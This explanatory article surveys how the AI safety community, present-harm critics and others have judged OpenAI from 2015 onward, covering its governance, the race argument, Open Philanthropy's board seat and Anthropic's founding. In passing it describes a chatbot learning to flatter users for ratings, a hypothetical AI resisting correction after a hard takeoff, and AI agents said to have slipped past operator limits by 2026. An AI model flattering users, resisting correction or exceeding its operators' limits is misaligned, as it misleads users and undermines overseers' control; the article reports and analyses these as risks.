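# Attitudes toward OpenAI among the public and the AI safety community, and the split between concern about future and present harms

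## OpenAI, the groups that judge it, and two kinds of worry about AI

OpenAI is an artificial intelligence (AI) company in San Francisco, best known for the chatbot ChatGPT. It builds and sells access to large language models, which are programs trained on vast amounts of text to write, answer questions and carry out tasks on a computer. It employs about 4,500 people. Its stated mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence, or AGI, "benefits all of humanity". AGI means AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual work.

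People who worry about AI disagree about OpenAI and about what to worry about. Some mainly fear that a future system will escape human control. Others point to harm that AI already does, such as when a biased program rejects job applicants or a chatbot misleads users. A person's main worry affects what they ask of OpenAI, though less neatly than the usual labels suggest.

### Three legal forms

Elon Musk, Sam Altman and nine others founded OpenAI in December 2015 as a nonprofit. It had no shareholders and paid out no profits, so its money had to come from donors. In 2019 OpenAI set up a "capped-profit" subsidiary that could take investment and offer its staff equity, as rival companies did. Investors could earn up to 100 times what they put in. The nonprofit controlled the subsidiary, and most of the nonprofit's directors could hold no financial interest in it, so on paper they had nothing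 to gain from higher profits.

In October 2025 the subsidiary dropped its cap on returns and became OpenAI Group PBC, a public benefit corporation, which is a for-profit company legally required to consider a stated public purpose. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept control, as Fortune (2025) reported. Former employees had fought an earlier plan that would have ended that control. The Foundation appoints the company's directors and can remove them at any time, but it is unclear how much this power matters in practice. The directors of a public benefit corporation decide for themselves how to weigh purpose against profit, and as of April 2026 all but one of the Foundation's directors also sat on the company's board, so they were largely supervising themselves.

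Microsoft, an early investor, held 27% of the company after the restructuring, a stake worth around $135 billion. OpenAI calculated that share across all owners, including employees and the Foundation, and put it at 32.5% excluding its then recent funding rounds. The Foundation held 26%, and employees and other investors held 47%. In 2026 Microsoft holds 23.3%, the Foundation 22.5%, and employees and other investors 54.2%. The Foundation's control does not shrink with its stake, because it rests on the right to appoint directors.

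The Foundation's interest in the company was worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). Of this, $140.2 billion was equity and the rest was rights to further shares. The New York Times report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) ranks the Foundation as the country's largest charity. It gave about $41 million in grants in 2025. The Foundation is also responsible for holding the company to its mission, and much of the argument about OpenAI's legal form is about whether it can do that when its own wealth depends on the company's value.

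### Who judges the company

The AI safety community consists of researchers, funders and advocates whose main concern is that advanced AI could escape human control or cause a catastrophe. It is close to effective altruism (EA), a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find the ways of doing the most good. For example, an effective altruist might compare charities by how many lives each saves per dollar, and donate to one that provides malaria nets rather than to a local museum. EA is also a major funder of AI safety work.

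Present-harm critics, often called the AI ethics community, are researchers and advocates mainly concerned with harms AI already causes, such as bias, labor exploitation, surveillance and injury to users. Their work and that of the AI safety community have different origins. *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) traces work on present harms to studies of algorithmic bias, critical theory and the social study of science and technology. The safety community's central problem goes back to mid-twentieth-century questions about how to control machines. Members of the two communities have often had little contact, which makes it easy for them to talk past each other.

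OpenAI's own employees judge it too, sometimes in open letters. Protest groups demonstrate against the company or organize boycotts. The general public knows OpenAI mostly through ChatGPT, and its opinion of the company has to be pieced together from polls.

These groups overlap a good deal. Effective altruist (EA) donors fund AI safety research, and many safety researchers consider themselves effective altruists, though others want nothing to do with the movement. OpenAI employs safety researchers, so part of the AI safety community sees the company from the inside and depends on it for a salary. Protesters outside OpenAI may be worried about human extinction, military contracts, or a child's conversations with a chatbot. Polls that find public distrust of AI companies usually don't show which of these concerns is behind it unless the pollsters asked.

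### Terms that both sides use, sometimes differently

AI safety researchers use "existential risk" to mean the risk of human extinction or of permanently ruining humanity's prospects. In this sense, an AI system that seized power and that nobody could ever remove would be an existential catastrophe even if everyone survived. Bristow and colleagues note that present-harm critics often use the term more broadly, for threats to the existence of a particular person or community. Two people can therefore agree that AI poses existential risks but mean different things.

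Longtermism is the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority. A longtermist may value a small reduction in the chance of extinction more than a large benefit to people alive now, because extinction would also prevent all later generations from existing. Many effective altruists hold this view, while many others in the movement work on global health or animal welfare. People can worry about extinction without being longtermists, since anyone who expects a dangerous AI system within twenty years has reason to fear for people who are already alive.

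Alignment means making AI systems pursue what their designers or users intend. A chatbot is mildly misaligned if its makers wanted it to inform people but it learned to flatter them because flattery earned good ratings in training. This definition leaves some hard questions open. Bristow and colleagues ask whether a system should follow people's stated preferences, their interests or their values, and whether it should serve one user or a whole society. People with few options often learn to want less, so a system that gives them what they ask for may serve them badly. The word "misalignment" can also be a euphemism that makes a discriminatory decision about someone's job or credit sound like an engineering fault.

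AGI is also hard to define. A single program that could draft a merger contract and plan a chemistry experiment, each as well as a good professional, would be well on the way to qualifying, but there is no agreed threshold. For some years the question had financial consequences, because the terms of OpenAI's contract with Microsoft depended partly on whether OpenAI had built AGI. The October 2025 version required an independent panel to verify any such claim. The two companies dropped the AGI clause in April 2026.

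### Why "near-term" and "long-term" are poor labels

Writers on AI have often sorted worries into "near-term" ones, such as a hiring program that marks down women's applications, and "long-term" ones, such as an AI system that its makers can no longer stop or correct.

The labels "near-term" and "long-term" are probably both wrong as descriptions of time. Bristow and colleagues point out that bias and inequality will be around for the foreseeable future. Failures to control AI may do significant harm within the next decade, if they have not already. Calling someone's concern near-term can also suggest that the person is short-sighted, while people who call their own concern long-term flatter themselves. The labels "ethics" and "safety" are not much better, because longtermism is itself a position in ethics, and a person stopped by the police because of a faulty algorithm would reasonably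 call that a matter of safety.

Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, found a more basic fault in the two labels, which use different criteria. They cite a 2017 career guide by the policy researcher Miles Brundage, which defined near-term issues as those society is dealing with today and long-term issues as those that arise mainly once AI is much more advanced. The first definition depends on the date and the second on the technology, so an issue can fit both or neither.

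The confusion has led people to argue about the wrong point. In 2016 the computer scientist Oren Etzioni disputed the philosopher Nick Bostrom's case that superhuman AI could threaten humanity, citing a survey in which experts did not expect such AI soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell, two researchers who took the risk seriously, replied that Bostrom's argument did not depend on superhuman AI coming soon. Prunkl and Whittlestone read the dispute as being about how important the problem was and whether anyone could usefully work on it yet, questions that a survey about dates could not settle.

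Their remedy was to split the distinction into four dimensions. *Capabilities* concerns how advanced the AI in question is. *Impacts* concerns how far into the future its effects lie. *Certainty* is about how well people understand the problem, and *extremity* about how large the harm might be. Each is a scale with a middle, and most concerns cover a stretch of it. The hiring tool and the loss of control come out roughly like this:

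| Dimension | A biased hiring tool | Loss of control over an AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | Current software, some of it quite simple | Mostly systems more capable than today's; how much more is in dispute |
| Impacts | Immediate for the applicant, with effects on pay and career for years | Anywhere from a few years off to the distant future, and possibly permanent |
| Certainty | High: auditors can send in matched applications and count the rejections | Low for the worst outcomes; higher for small failures in existing systems |
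| Extremity | Serious for each person, and wide if many employers buy the same tool | Up to human extinction |

The old labels do little harm when applied to these two concerns, since the hiring tool sits near one end of every row and loss of control near the other. The scheme is more useful for concerns that sit near different ends on different rows. If most large employers bought the same hiring tool and it shut one group out of good jobs for a generation, the software would still be ordinary, but its impact would be large and long-lasting. Prunkl and Whittlestone raised this kind of case when they asked whether injustice from current algorithms could have irreversible consequences for inequality. They focused most of their own research on the longer-run effects of present or slightly better AI, mainly because such questions had received less attention than others. Loss of control can also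 sit at a different point on some rows. By 2026, some AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, had slipped past the limits their operators set. In such cases the capabilities already exist, and investigators have an actual event to study.

Capabilities and impacts describe what a researcher studies, while certainty and extremity come closer to explaining why. Andrew Ng, a prominent AI researcher, was arguing from certainty when he compared worry about advanced AI to worry about overpopulation on Mars. A funder who prefers problems that could affect more people more deeply is arguing from extremity. These motives conflict because the largest possible harms tend to have the least evidence, and Prunkl and Whittlestone suspect that this tension is a central cause of the divide.

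None of the four scales measures who gets hurt. Prunkl and Whittlestone treat this separately as a moral disagreement, since someone who puts the worst-off first is likely to work on social justice however certain or extreme other risks may be. Many present-harm critics object mainly that the losses from the hiring tool fall on people who already had less. A score based only on how many people the tool affects and how much they lose leaves that out.

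### More than two camps

Bristow and colleagues treat the same divide as a matter of people and loyalties. In the caricature they describe, one camp cares about social harms, blames society for them and thinks AI is overhyped, while the other cares about extinction, treats it as a technical problem and believes the hype. They want to argue people out of this picture, but they acknowledge that the camps do differ. They suggest that one root difference is over how likely uncontrollable AI is. The safety community generally expects that, if the technology keeps developing, someone will eventually be able to build autonomous systems that humans cannot control at all. Present-harm critics consider the chance of this negligible or zero in the foreseeable future. That estimate affects many other judgments, including how to divide research money and whether the other side is arguing in good faith.

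Yet many people fit neither description. The stereotypes overlap, people within each camp disagree, and many combine views that the caricature assigns to opposite sides. Someone can think that chatbots are overhyped and still want rules for much stronger systems, or spend a career on algorithmic bias and also fear loss of control. Other groups, such as security specialists, open-source developers and the accelerationists who want AI built faster, fall outside both camps. Bristow and colleagues base this on a reading of the public debate rather than a survey, so their essay cannot show how common it is to hold both concerns. It does show that the two concerns are compatible, even if the distraction argument is right that talk of future catastrophe draws attention and money away from present harms.

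The labels "AI safety community" and "present-harm critics" therefore describe where people put most of their effort, and are a poor guide to what else they believe. Despite their quarrels, both groups support many of the same regulations, think that technology companies usually do not take their responsibilities seriously, and tend to blame competitive pressure and weak accountability for the harms they fear. A safety researcher and a critic of biased software can distrust OpenAI equally but ask it different questions. The researcher may ask whether the company could shut down the system it is about to train, while the critic may ask who labeled the training data, what they were paid, and where an injured user can complain.

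## How AI safety researchers and effective altruists saw OpenAI from 2015 to 2022

OpenAI's founders shared the AI safety community's fear of advanced AI, but many people in that community thought the founders' first plan for dealing with it, which was to give AI away, was dangerous. In December 2015 the founders announced that they wanted AI "as broadly and evenly distributed as possible", and Sam Altman told the journalist Steven Levy that anything OpenAI developed would be available to everyone. The founders feared that one company, such as Google, would hold an AI vastly more powerful than anyone else's.

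Levy asked whether this would also help a "Dr. Evil." Elon Musk said the founders had debated that quite a bit. Altman answered that most people are good, so many AIs in ordinary hands would probably stop the occasional bad actor. He said that if there were only one very powerful AI, nothing could counteract it if it went wrong or Dr. Evil got hold of it.

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist whose blog many effective altruists read, replied the same month in *Should AI Be Open?* (2015). He objected that the exchange assumed somebody would be able to control a superhuman AI. He imagined two researchers racing to build one. Dr. Good understands that a badly designed AI could destroy humanity and will test his own for as long as necessary, while Dr. Amoral wants to finish first. Testing takes years, so Dr. Amoral would win a fair race. The hope had always been that the best researchers would join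 Dr. Good and give him an advantage. But if Dr. Good publishes his work, Dr. Amoral can download it and switch it on while Dr. Good is still testing, so the most careless person with a large enough computer sets the pace for everybody.

### Why the speed of progress mattered

Much of this disagreement depended on how fast AI would improve. If AI took decades to pass from below human ability to above it, several developers would have systems of about equal strength at any given time. Each new system would be only a little stronger than the one before, so people could find its faults in time to correct them. If one system went wrong or served a criminal, the others could restrain it. The main remaining danger would be somebody keeping the technology to themselves, and publishing it would prevent that. Alexander accepted that OpenAI's plan made most sense in such a world.

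The change could instead be sudden, a "hard takeoff". In Alexander's example, a system as smart as a cow on January 1 has started building a ring around the sun by February 1. The first system to make that jump would have no equals, however many people held copies of the earlier code. Tests on the cow-level version would have revealed little about the later one, which would have many more ways to cause trouble and might resist correction. The best protection would be for the leading developer to stop before the jump and test for as long as necessary. But if that developer had published the code, someone less patient could make the jump first.

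Alexander's reasons for expecting a jump were mostly analogies. Evolution took about twenty million years to get from cows with sharp horns to hominids with sharp spears, but only tens of thousands more to get to people with nuclear weapons. He also suspected that human brains differ from chimpanzee brains only in size and a few simple tweaks. If so, programmers might get from cow-level to human-level AI largely by simulating more neurons. Progress since then has been more gradual than he feared. A researcher who joined OpenAI in 2021, looking back in *What just happened?*, credits the alignment researcher Paul Christiano with correctly predicting a much slower takeoff than Eliezer Yudkowsky had. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the first groups to work on alignment. So far the evidence favors the founders' assumption about speed, although OpenAI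 had begun withholding some of its research long before anyone could know that.

Alexander also doubted that AI controlled by a few was as frightening as the founders thought. He argued that Microsoft had once seemed certain to dominate computing before Apple and Google overtook it, that software costs almost nothing to copy, and that governments can break up or regulate a company that grows too strong. None of the bad outcomes he could picture seemed to him to matter much compared with extinction. He quickly dismissed concerns about corporate power, which present-harm critics later made one of their main objections to OpenAI.

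Nick Bostrom, whose warnings about superhuman AI had influenced OpenAI's founders, took a more balanced view of openness. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), he separated the control problem, which is essentially alignment, from the political problem of getting whoever holds a powerful AI to use it for the common good. He thought openness would help with part of the political problem, because a small group would be less likely to capture all the benefits, but would probably make the control problem worse.

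He argued that if everyone has the same algorithms, developers differ only in their computing power and data, so the front-runner's lead shrinks. Suppose an AI needs six more months of safety work after it is otherwise finished. A team that is a year ahead can do the work and still be first, but a team three months ahead has to choose between doing the work and keeping its lead. The same choice comes up if a safe AI runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one. The more teams there are near the front, the more likely it is that at least one will go ahead without the safeguards.

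Bostrom also questioned Altman's hope that many AIs would keep each other in check. He argued that AIs built from the same published code might all have the same flaw, and that having many AIs would not necessarily lead them to act in people's interests. He pointed out that the existence of many competing humans did little to protect the other hominid species that once lived alongside them.

Still, he did not conclude that AI developers should be secretive. He thought openness about safety techniques and a developer's goals was probably good, and that publishing basic research did more good than harm in the short and medium term. How open developers should be also depends on whose welfare counts. Almost 1% of the world's population dies each year, so someone who cares mainly about people now alive has a reason to want a beneficial superintelligence sooner, while someone who gives equal weight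 to all future generations has more reason to wait until it is safe.

OpenAI moved toward its critics' position on openness fairly quickly. By early 2017 it had written on its website that it expected to "create formal processes for keeping technologies private when there are safety concerns". That settled much of the dispute over openness, but not the question of whether the world was better off with another leading AI developer.

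### Open Philanthropy's seat on the board

Open Philanthropy, a foundation close to effective altruism and already a leading funder of AI safety work, decided that it was better to be involved with OpenAI than to stand apart. *OpenAI — General Support* (2017) sets out the terms of the foundation's grant that March, which would give OpenAI $30 million in three equal yearly payments. Holden Karnofsky, the foundation's executive director, would join OpenAI's board and oversee its safety and governance work jointly with one other director. The foundation received no equity. OpenAI had first asked about money for safety research, and the foundation had responded with this larger proposal.

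Open Philanthropy said that the case for the grant "hinges on the benefits we anticipate from our partnership". It reasoned that if AI capable of transforming society arrived within twenty years, the few organizations building it would have far more influence over the outcome than organizations that only studied the risks. It thought OpenAI and DeepMind, a London laboratory owned by Google, were the two best placed. Karnofsky planned to visit OpenAI about once a week and argue for alignment research and serious study of future policy problems. Working with a respected laboratory might also make safety research more credible to AI researchers, many of whom still thought it eccentric.

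A version of this argument is older than OpenAI. Open Philanthropy's *Paul Christiano, PhD Student, Theory of Computing Group* (2015) records a conversation from the foundation's early research into AI risk. Christiano was very unsure whether faster AI progress would raise or lower existential risk overall. But according to Open Philanthropy's summary, he thought a funder worried about safety would probably reduce the risk by entering the field, even if some of its money sped up AI, because the funder might push the field in a safer direction.

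The foundation acknowledged that it had not shared OpenAI's original confidence in distributing AI broadly, because keeping some breakthroughs secure might prove important. OpenAI's newer statements no longer clearly conflicted with this view, but the two organizations had started from different assumptions, and the foundation thought they might disagree again.

The foundation also planned to ask in later reviews whether the partnership had changed what OpenAI did or what the foundation thought, whether OpenAI was still among the leading research groups, and whether its leaders and the foundation still agreed about the risks. After three years, renewal would depend on whether OpenAI seemed to be a significant force for reducing risk, or whether the foundation's involvement was helping it become one. These were sensible questions, though none directly addressed whether OpenAI was making other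 developers hurry.

At the end of its account, the foundation disclosed that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were its technical advisers and lived in the same house as Karnofsky. Karnofsky was also engaged to Amodei's sister, Daniela. The foundation had picked out OpenAI and DeepMind as the leading organizations largely on the views of its technical advisers, so at least two of the people whose judgment it relied on worked at the organization it was funding. These ties don't make the judgment wrong, and few people understood the field at the time, but outsiders had good reason to want someone else to check the case.

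### The race argument

Benjamin Hoffman, a blogger who had once shared a house with Christiano, thought the grant would make the problem worse. Hoffman (2017), in *OpenAI makes humanity less safe*, gave an early and full statement of the race argument, the claim that adding another leading AI developer makes all of them hurry and neglect safety. It runs roughly as follows:

1. Making a superintelligent AI safe is harder than making it powerful, so a team in a hurry is likely to get the power right and the safety wrong.
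2. Beyond some threshold an AI may improve itself faster than people can respond, which leaves only one chance to get safety right.
3. A team with a close rival has a reason to skip safety steps. Each team trusts itself more than the other, so each would rather release a system it isn't sure about than let the other go first.
4. DeepMind had a comfortable lead, and could have afforded to stop and check its work, until OpenAI became a credible competitor.
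5. OpenAI's published results help to create more competitors, some of whom may care less about safety.

It follows that OpenAI makes DeepMind more dangerous, however dangerous DeepMind was to begin with. The argument holds even if everyone at OpenAI is careful and well-meaning, as Hoffman thought many of them were.

Bostrom's six-month example supports the third premise. The second depends on a fairly sudden takeoff, although companies can also cut corners in a race that lasts for years. The fourth is the easiest to dispute. Christiano, who left OpenAI in 2021, later called the arrangement in which only DeepMind worked on AGI "relatively flimsy". If another well-funded rival would soon have appeared anyway, OpenAI's founding changed who the rival was and how early it arrived, and most of the remaining argument is about how many years earlier that was.

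Hoffman thought it more likely that OpenAI's research had little to do with superintelligence. In that case, the company would do harm by drawing money, talent and Karnofsky's time away from groups such as MIRI that worked on alignment directly. This half of his argument now looks mistaken, because alignment researchers spend much of their time on large language models descended from OpenAI's.

In a second essay, *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive* (2017), Hoffman criticized the price. He noted that the $30 million grant was about 3% of the billion dollars that OpenAI's backers had pledged, but by his count more than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined. If the sum meant little to OpenAI, he argued, it must be getting something else from the deal, most obviously an endorsement. Commenters objected that OpenAI already had famous founders and all the talent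 it wanted, and that money pledged is not the same as money received. Hoffman replied that he was less worried about people who already followed the subject than about someone who, a year later, might take the grant as a sign of approval when deciding where to put their efforts.

He was probably right about this. By 2021, 80,000 Hours, a career service for effective altruists, listed several jobs at OpenAI, including some outside safety. In a 2023 discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, one commenter thought the grant was quite likely the best Open Philanthropy had ever made, but gave the same main drawback. The commenter thought the money had hardly sped OpenAI up, but guessed that effective altruists working there had brought advanced AI closer by something like six months to three years. The grant was not responsible for most of them being there. In the commenter's view, the endorsement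 had mattered more than the money.

Karnofsky defended the grant in a 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He agreed that faster progress leaves less time to prepare and that this is bad, other things being equal. But he thought OpenAI had set some important precedents and was probably more interested in the risks than the company that would otherwise have taken its place. He also judged the grant separately from OpenAI itself, because the grant had given Open Philanthropy a part in the company's early decisions. He did not count the grant among Open Philanthropy's worse ones.

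Evidence of what the seat achieved is hard to find. Someone who had reviewed the 2016 correspondence and discussed it with Karnofsky said that Karnofsky had made room for safety and governance concerns and encouraged OpenAI's other leaders to spend time on them. The same person saw essentially no chance that OpenAI would have failed to start without the grant, and thought it more likely that OpenAI would have needed to raise money sooner and would have set up its for-profit arm before 2019. This is a fair response to anyone who thinks Open Philanthropy created OpenAI, but it is a weaker response to Hoffman, who had already assumed that OpenAI didn't need the money.

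### Microsoft, GPT-2 and the push for scale

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write several plausible paragraphs on almost any subject. It released only a small version at first because it feared that people would use the full model to produce fake news and spam. It released larger versions over the next nine months, ending with the full model in November, after seeing no strong evidence of misuse. The safety community saw the delay as an encouraging change from 2015, because a leading developer had shown that it was willing to withhold a model. Many other AI researchers called the delay a publicity stunt.

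The same year was less encouraging for anyone who had trusted OpenAI's nonprofit structure. OpenAI set up its capped-profit subsidiary in March 2019, and Microsoft invested $1 billion in July. OpenAI did have written safeguards. The subsidiary's investors signed documents stating that the mission took precedence over profit and that the business might never make a profit. OpenAI's 2018 charter also responded directly to the race argument. It committed OpenAI to stop competing with another safety-conscious project, and to help it, if that project had similar values and came close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

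The promise was unusual, but OpenAI alone would decide which projects qualified, and it would apply only near the end of a race. One critic later asked why a company worried about the final stage of a race should keep doing things that drew more competitors into it.

Some of the people pushing hardest for bigger models were safety researchers. Dario Amodei, who led much of OpenAI's safety work, told the journalist Karen Hao in 2019 that he wanted a model strong enough to have "a meaningful conversation about human values and preferences". Hao reports in *Empire of AI* that he argued for enlarging the language model as fast as possible but delaying its release, so that OpenAI would have a long lead and time to make the model safe. His team trained GPT-3 on 10,000 of the most powerful chips then available, when a university laboratory might have ten. Some colleagues wanted to move more gradually.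 According to *What just happened?*, Christiano also opposed the strategy.

The plan has the same logic as Bostrom's six-month example, in which a large lead lets a careful team stop. It only works if the lead lasts. In 2020 Amodei's colleagues published a paper showing how reliably language models improved with more data, computing power and size, and that June OpenAI began selling access to GPT-3. Hao describes researchers at Google, DeepMind and Facebook asking for the resources to build something similar, though their managers mostly held back until ChatGPT appeared at the end of 2022. Scale had also helped OpenAI raise money. Bill Gates was the last person at Microsoft to resist its 2019 deal with OpenAI, and an enlarged GPT-2 that could summarize documents reduced his opposition enough for the deal to go through.

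Critics focused on present harms also objected to GPT-3, particularly over bias. Meanwhile, the people who had built it were falling out with OpenAI's leaders.

### The departures that led to Anthropic

At the end of December 2020, OpenAI announced that Dario Amodei was leaving, and that he and a few colleagues were planning a project that would probably focus more on research and less on products. They announced the new company, Anthropic, in May 2021. Its founders included Daniela Amodei, several people behind GPT-3, and Chris Olah, who had led OpenAI's research on interpretability, the study of what goes on inside AI models. They said they wanted to put safety first and build AI systems that people could understand and steer, but they said little in public against OpenAI. Alexander, who followed the field closely, wrote that many of OpenAI's top alignment researchers had left "for poorly-understood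 reasons".

The founders explained their departure more fully later. In 2023 Dario Amodei told interviewers that his group had believed that models would keep improving with scale and that scaling needed safety work alongside it. In November 2024 he told the podcaster Lex Fridman that neither the Microsoft deal nor selling products had been the reason for leaving. He had come to think it was unproductive to keep arguing with someone else's vision and better to build his own with people he trusted. When he gave these reasons, Anthropic was already one of OpenAI's main rivals and he had an interest in how the split looked, so they are weaker evidence than a statement from 2020 would have been.

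Other evidence suggests that safety was a large part of why people left OpenAI. Christiano wrote in 2022 that many safety-focused staff had opposed decisions that sped up AI, and that this was ultimately related to many of the departures, though not directly to his own. He had left to do independent alignment research and did not join Anthropic.

Anthropic gave safety-minded engineers somewhere else to work, but under the race argument, three leading developers were worse than two. Its early investors included Jaan Tallinn, Dustin Moskovitz and Sam Bankman-Fried, all major donors to causes that effective altruists supported. Moskovitz was also the main funder of Open Philanthropy. People close to the community that had helped to pay for a seat on OpenAI's board were now funding its competitor. Tallinn later defended his investment by arguing that prominent AI founders have no trouble raising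 money, so Anthropic would have existed without him. The person who had looked into the 2017 grant defended it in much the same way. This defense may be true each time, but a community that always accepts it has no way to object to any new AI company.

### Arguing in public, 2020 to 2022

OpenAI got little public criticism from the safety community in these years for an organization of its importance. In August 2020 the alignment researcher Adam Shimi asked on LessWrong, a forum many people in the community use, whether OpenAI's work might unintentionally increase existential risk. A former MIRI employee replied that the answer depends on what would happen otherwise, such as whether OpenAI's staff would stop working on AI if it closed or take jobs at Google. Another commenter thought it better for OpenAI to build a powerful system in 2024 than for someone else to build it in 2026, because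 two extra years would do little for alignment research while a worse owner could do a lot of damage.

The argument grew angrier in 2021, when Yudkowsky wrote on Twitter that OpenAI's launch had "trashed humanity's chances of survival". Someone then asked in a post on the Effective Altruism Forum why, if he was even partly right, readers weren't "freaking out". Many of the people outsiders trusted to keep watch over OpenAI had just left, and Altman had said he spent most of his time trying to bring about a good outcome rather than prevent a bad one. The post listed steps a worried person could take, such as persuading Microsoft employees to oppose their company's funding of OpenAI, or getting other AI organizations to refuse to hire anyone who stayed at OpenAI in a non-safety job after January 2022. The writer was not advocating these steps, but wanted to know why nobody else was.

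The best reply was that OpenAI's goodwill was very valuable. OpenAI was one of the world's leading AI laboratories, and it listened to the safety community at least sometimes. Jan Leike, a respected alignment researcher, had just joined to run its alignment team. Other companies, such as Vicarious and Numenta, said they were trying to build AGI but did no safety research, and nobody was proposing to shun them. If the safety community attacked OpenAI with little inside knowledge, it could lose its influence without slowing AI development.

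But people with inside knowledge were not free to share it, so former employees' silence was poor evidence that they approved of OpenAI. Geoffrey Irving, who had left OpenAI for DeepMind in 2019, wrote in the same discussion that people with inside experience and a negative impression felt constrained. Some of them, like him, also worked for a competitor, which gave them a conflict of interest. By 2022 LessWrong users were complaining about the non-disparagement agreements that some former staff had signed.

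In October 2021, participants in a LessWrong thread on how to deal with OpenAI argued partly about whether to discuss the question in public. One thought public debate would be useless, because outsiders did not understand OpenAI's incentives or plans, and risky, because its staff included friends who would feel that people were plotting against them. Another accepted the risk of a culture war but saw no reason to give up honest attempts to think in public.

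Staff at OpenAI had mostly stayed out of these discussions. In August 2022 Jacob Hilton, a researcher there, published the fullest defense from inside the company, *Common misconceptions about OpenAI* (Hilton, 2022), after Altman had reviewed a draft. Hilton estimated that about 100 of OpenAI's researchers worked on capabilities, 30 on alignment and 15 on policy, and he conceded that most employees had not joined mainly to reduce existential risk. He thought the company should do more alignment work, and if forced to choose, he would guess that it should slow its capabilities work. But he believed that its leaders took the danger seriously, and that several of its teams were good places to work on reducing it.

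He thought the disagreement was mostly about predictions. Compared with the safety community, OpenAI's leaders expected slower progress, were more hopeful that experiments on existing models would solve alignment, and worried more about bad actors building AGI. He expected them to change their minds if given clear evidence. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, replied that waiting for clear evidence was the problem, because an AI can seem fine while it is weak and go wrong only once it is strong, when the evidence comes too late. Richard Ngo, another researcher, disagreed. He expected many small failures first, and thought the harder problem would be knowing how to fix them.

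One commenter rewrote Hilton's whole post as a defense of the tobacco company Philip Morris. Another objected to his statement that, of the seven people on the main alignment team when Anthropic split off, four were still at OpenAI and none had gone to Anthropic. The commenter called this literally true but misleading, because many safety-minded people had worked in other jobs, including engineering, and had left over disagreements that were mostly about safety. Hilton added a note that the figure did not give the full picture.

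### Whether to join, fund or shun

In the comments under Hilton's post, Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, estimated that about ten people at OpenAI were doing real safety work, not thirty. He did not count work on WebGPT, a version of GPT-3 that could search the web, or InstructGPT, a version trained to follow instructions, because he thought both mainly made AI more powerful. Hilton, who had led WebGPT, said his aim was to make models more truthful.

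Both descriptions were probably accurate. InstructGPT relied on reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and the model is trained to give the kind they prefer. Christiano and others had developed the method as alignment research. *What just happened?* recounts that raters preferred the answers of a small InstructGPT model to those of a model with more than a hundred times as many parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. A model that does what people ask is both better aligned and a much better product. ChatGPT, which OpenAI released three months after Hilton's post, drew on both projects, and a member of the team described it as "WebGPT minus the Web". Christiano has argued that ChatGPT would have had much the same effect without this training method. The InstructGPT result is some evidence against him, although it measured raters' preferences,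 not how many people would use a chatbot.

If alignment research also speeds up AI, someone thinking of joining OpenAI has to weigh the benefit of the research against the harm of the speedup. Christiano's comments under the same post are useful here because he had worked at OpenAI and was willing to criticize both the company and its critics. He thought OpenAI had meaningfully hastened advanced AI and had not taken the downside seriously enough. If it were focused on the long-term future, he wrote, it should not be releasing improved systems and probably should not be developing them. But he also thought LessWrong users greatly overestimated the harm done so far. He guessed that bringing advanced AI forward by a year lowered humanity's chance of survival by less than one percentage point.

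Christiano also described the hardware overhang argument, a common defense at OpenAI. If researchers hold back while computer chips keep improving, somebody may later apply the old ideas to a huge stock of new chips, and AI could advance suddenly. On this view, some early progress makes later progress slower and less dangerous. Christiano thought the effect was real and larger than the benefit of the extra work that the small safety community of the time would have done with more years. He still did not think it justified going faster, partly because a delay would also have given that community time to grow.

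The retrospective *What just happened?* is much more critical of the overhang argument. It argues that people used the overhang to defend speeding up whichever part of AI they happened to work on, and assumed that something else would slow progress. They mostly relied on the limited supply of chips to do this, but excitement about AI has since drawn enormous sums into making more of them. This is a strong objection to using the overhang to justify hurrying, though it relies on knowledge that nobody had in 2017.

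Of the ways to get involved with OpenAI, funding it probably mattered least, since it had other donors and later Microsoft. The case was weakest for taking a job there to make models more powerful in the hope of helping safety, because this was fairly certain to speed up AI development and might not make it safer. Working on alignment there was easier to defend, as was sitting on the board, where the directors had real powers and used them in November 2023. But influence from inside depends on people being willing to object publicly or leave when they lose an argument. The Anthropic founders left but said little about why, and Christiano made his criticisms after he had gone.

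Nobody seriously tried the alternative, which was to shun the company, so we can't know whether it would have worked. Opinion never became uniform. As late as 2023, one prominent safety advocate signed an open letter calling for a pause in giant AI experiments, but also wrote, in *My May 2023 priorities for AI x-safety* (2023), of feeling positive about OpenAI overall. Fear of losing access kept some criticism quiet. In *What just happened?*, a researcher describes returning to Shimi's 2020 post and being horrified to find that they had voted it down, probably out of fear that it would alienate OpenAI. In March 2026, Hilton added a note to his defense of the company, withdrawing many of the opinions in it and warning readers that OpenAI and its leaders had "a strong tendency to make misleading statements".

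## Critics of present harms and their dispute with the AI safety movement, 2020 to 2023

While safety researchers argued about whether to work for OpenAI, other researchers objected to what the company and its rivals were already building. They asked questions that matter whether or not AI ever escapes human control: where the training text came from, who had labeled it, how much the labelers were paid, and who would profit from it.

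One of the best known of these critics is the computer scientist Timnit Gebru, who led Google's ethical AI team with Margaret Mitchell. In 2020 Gebru refused to take her name off a paper about the dangers of large language models, and lost her job. According to TIME's *Timnit Gebru*, she says Google fired her, while Google says she resigned. Google dismissed Mitchell a few months later, and she appears on the published paper as "Shmargaret Shmitchell". Some effective altruists sympathized, and *How to engage with AI 4 Social Justice actors*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls the dismissals unfair and a sign of what can happen when a few firms hold too much unaccountable power.

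### The case against OpenAI's models

Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021), in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, asked whether language models could be too big. They called such a model a "stochastic parrot" because, in their view, it strings likely words together without understanding them. GPT-3 was the only OpenAI model among the twelve they listed, and Google had built several of the others. But the criticism applied more and more to OpenAI as it turned its models into products for the public.

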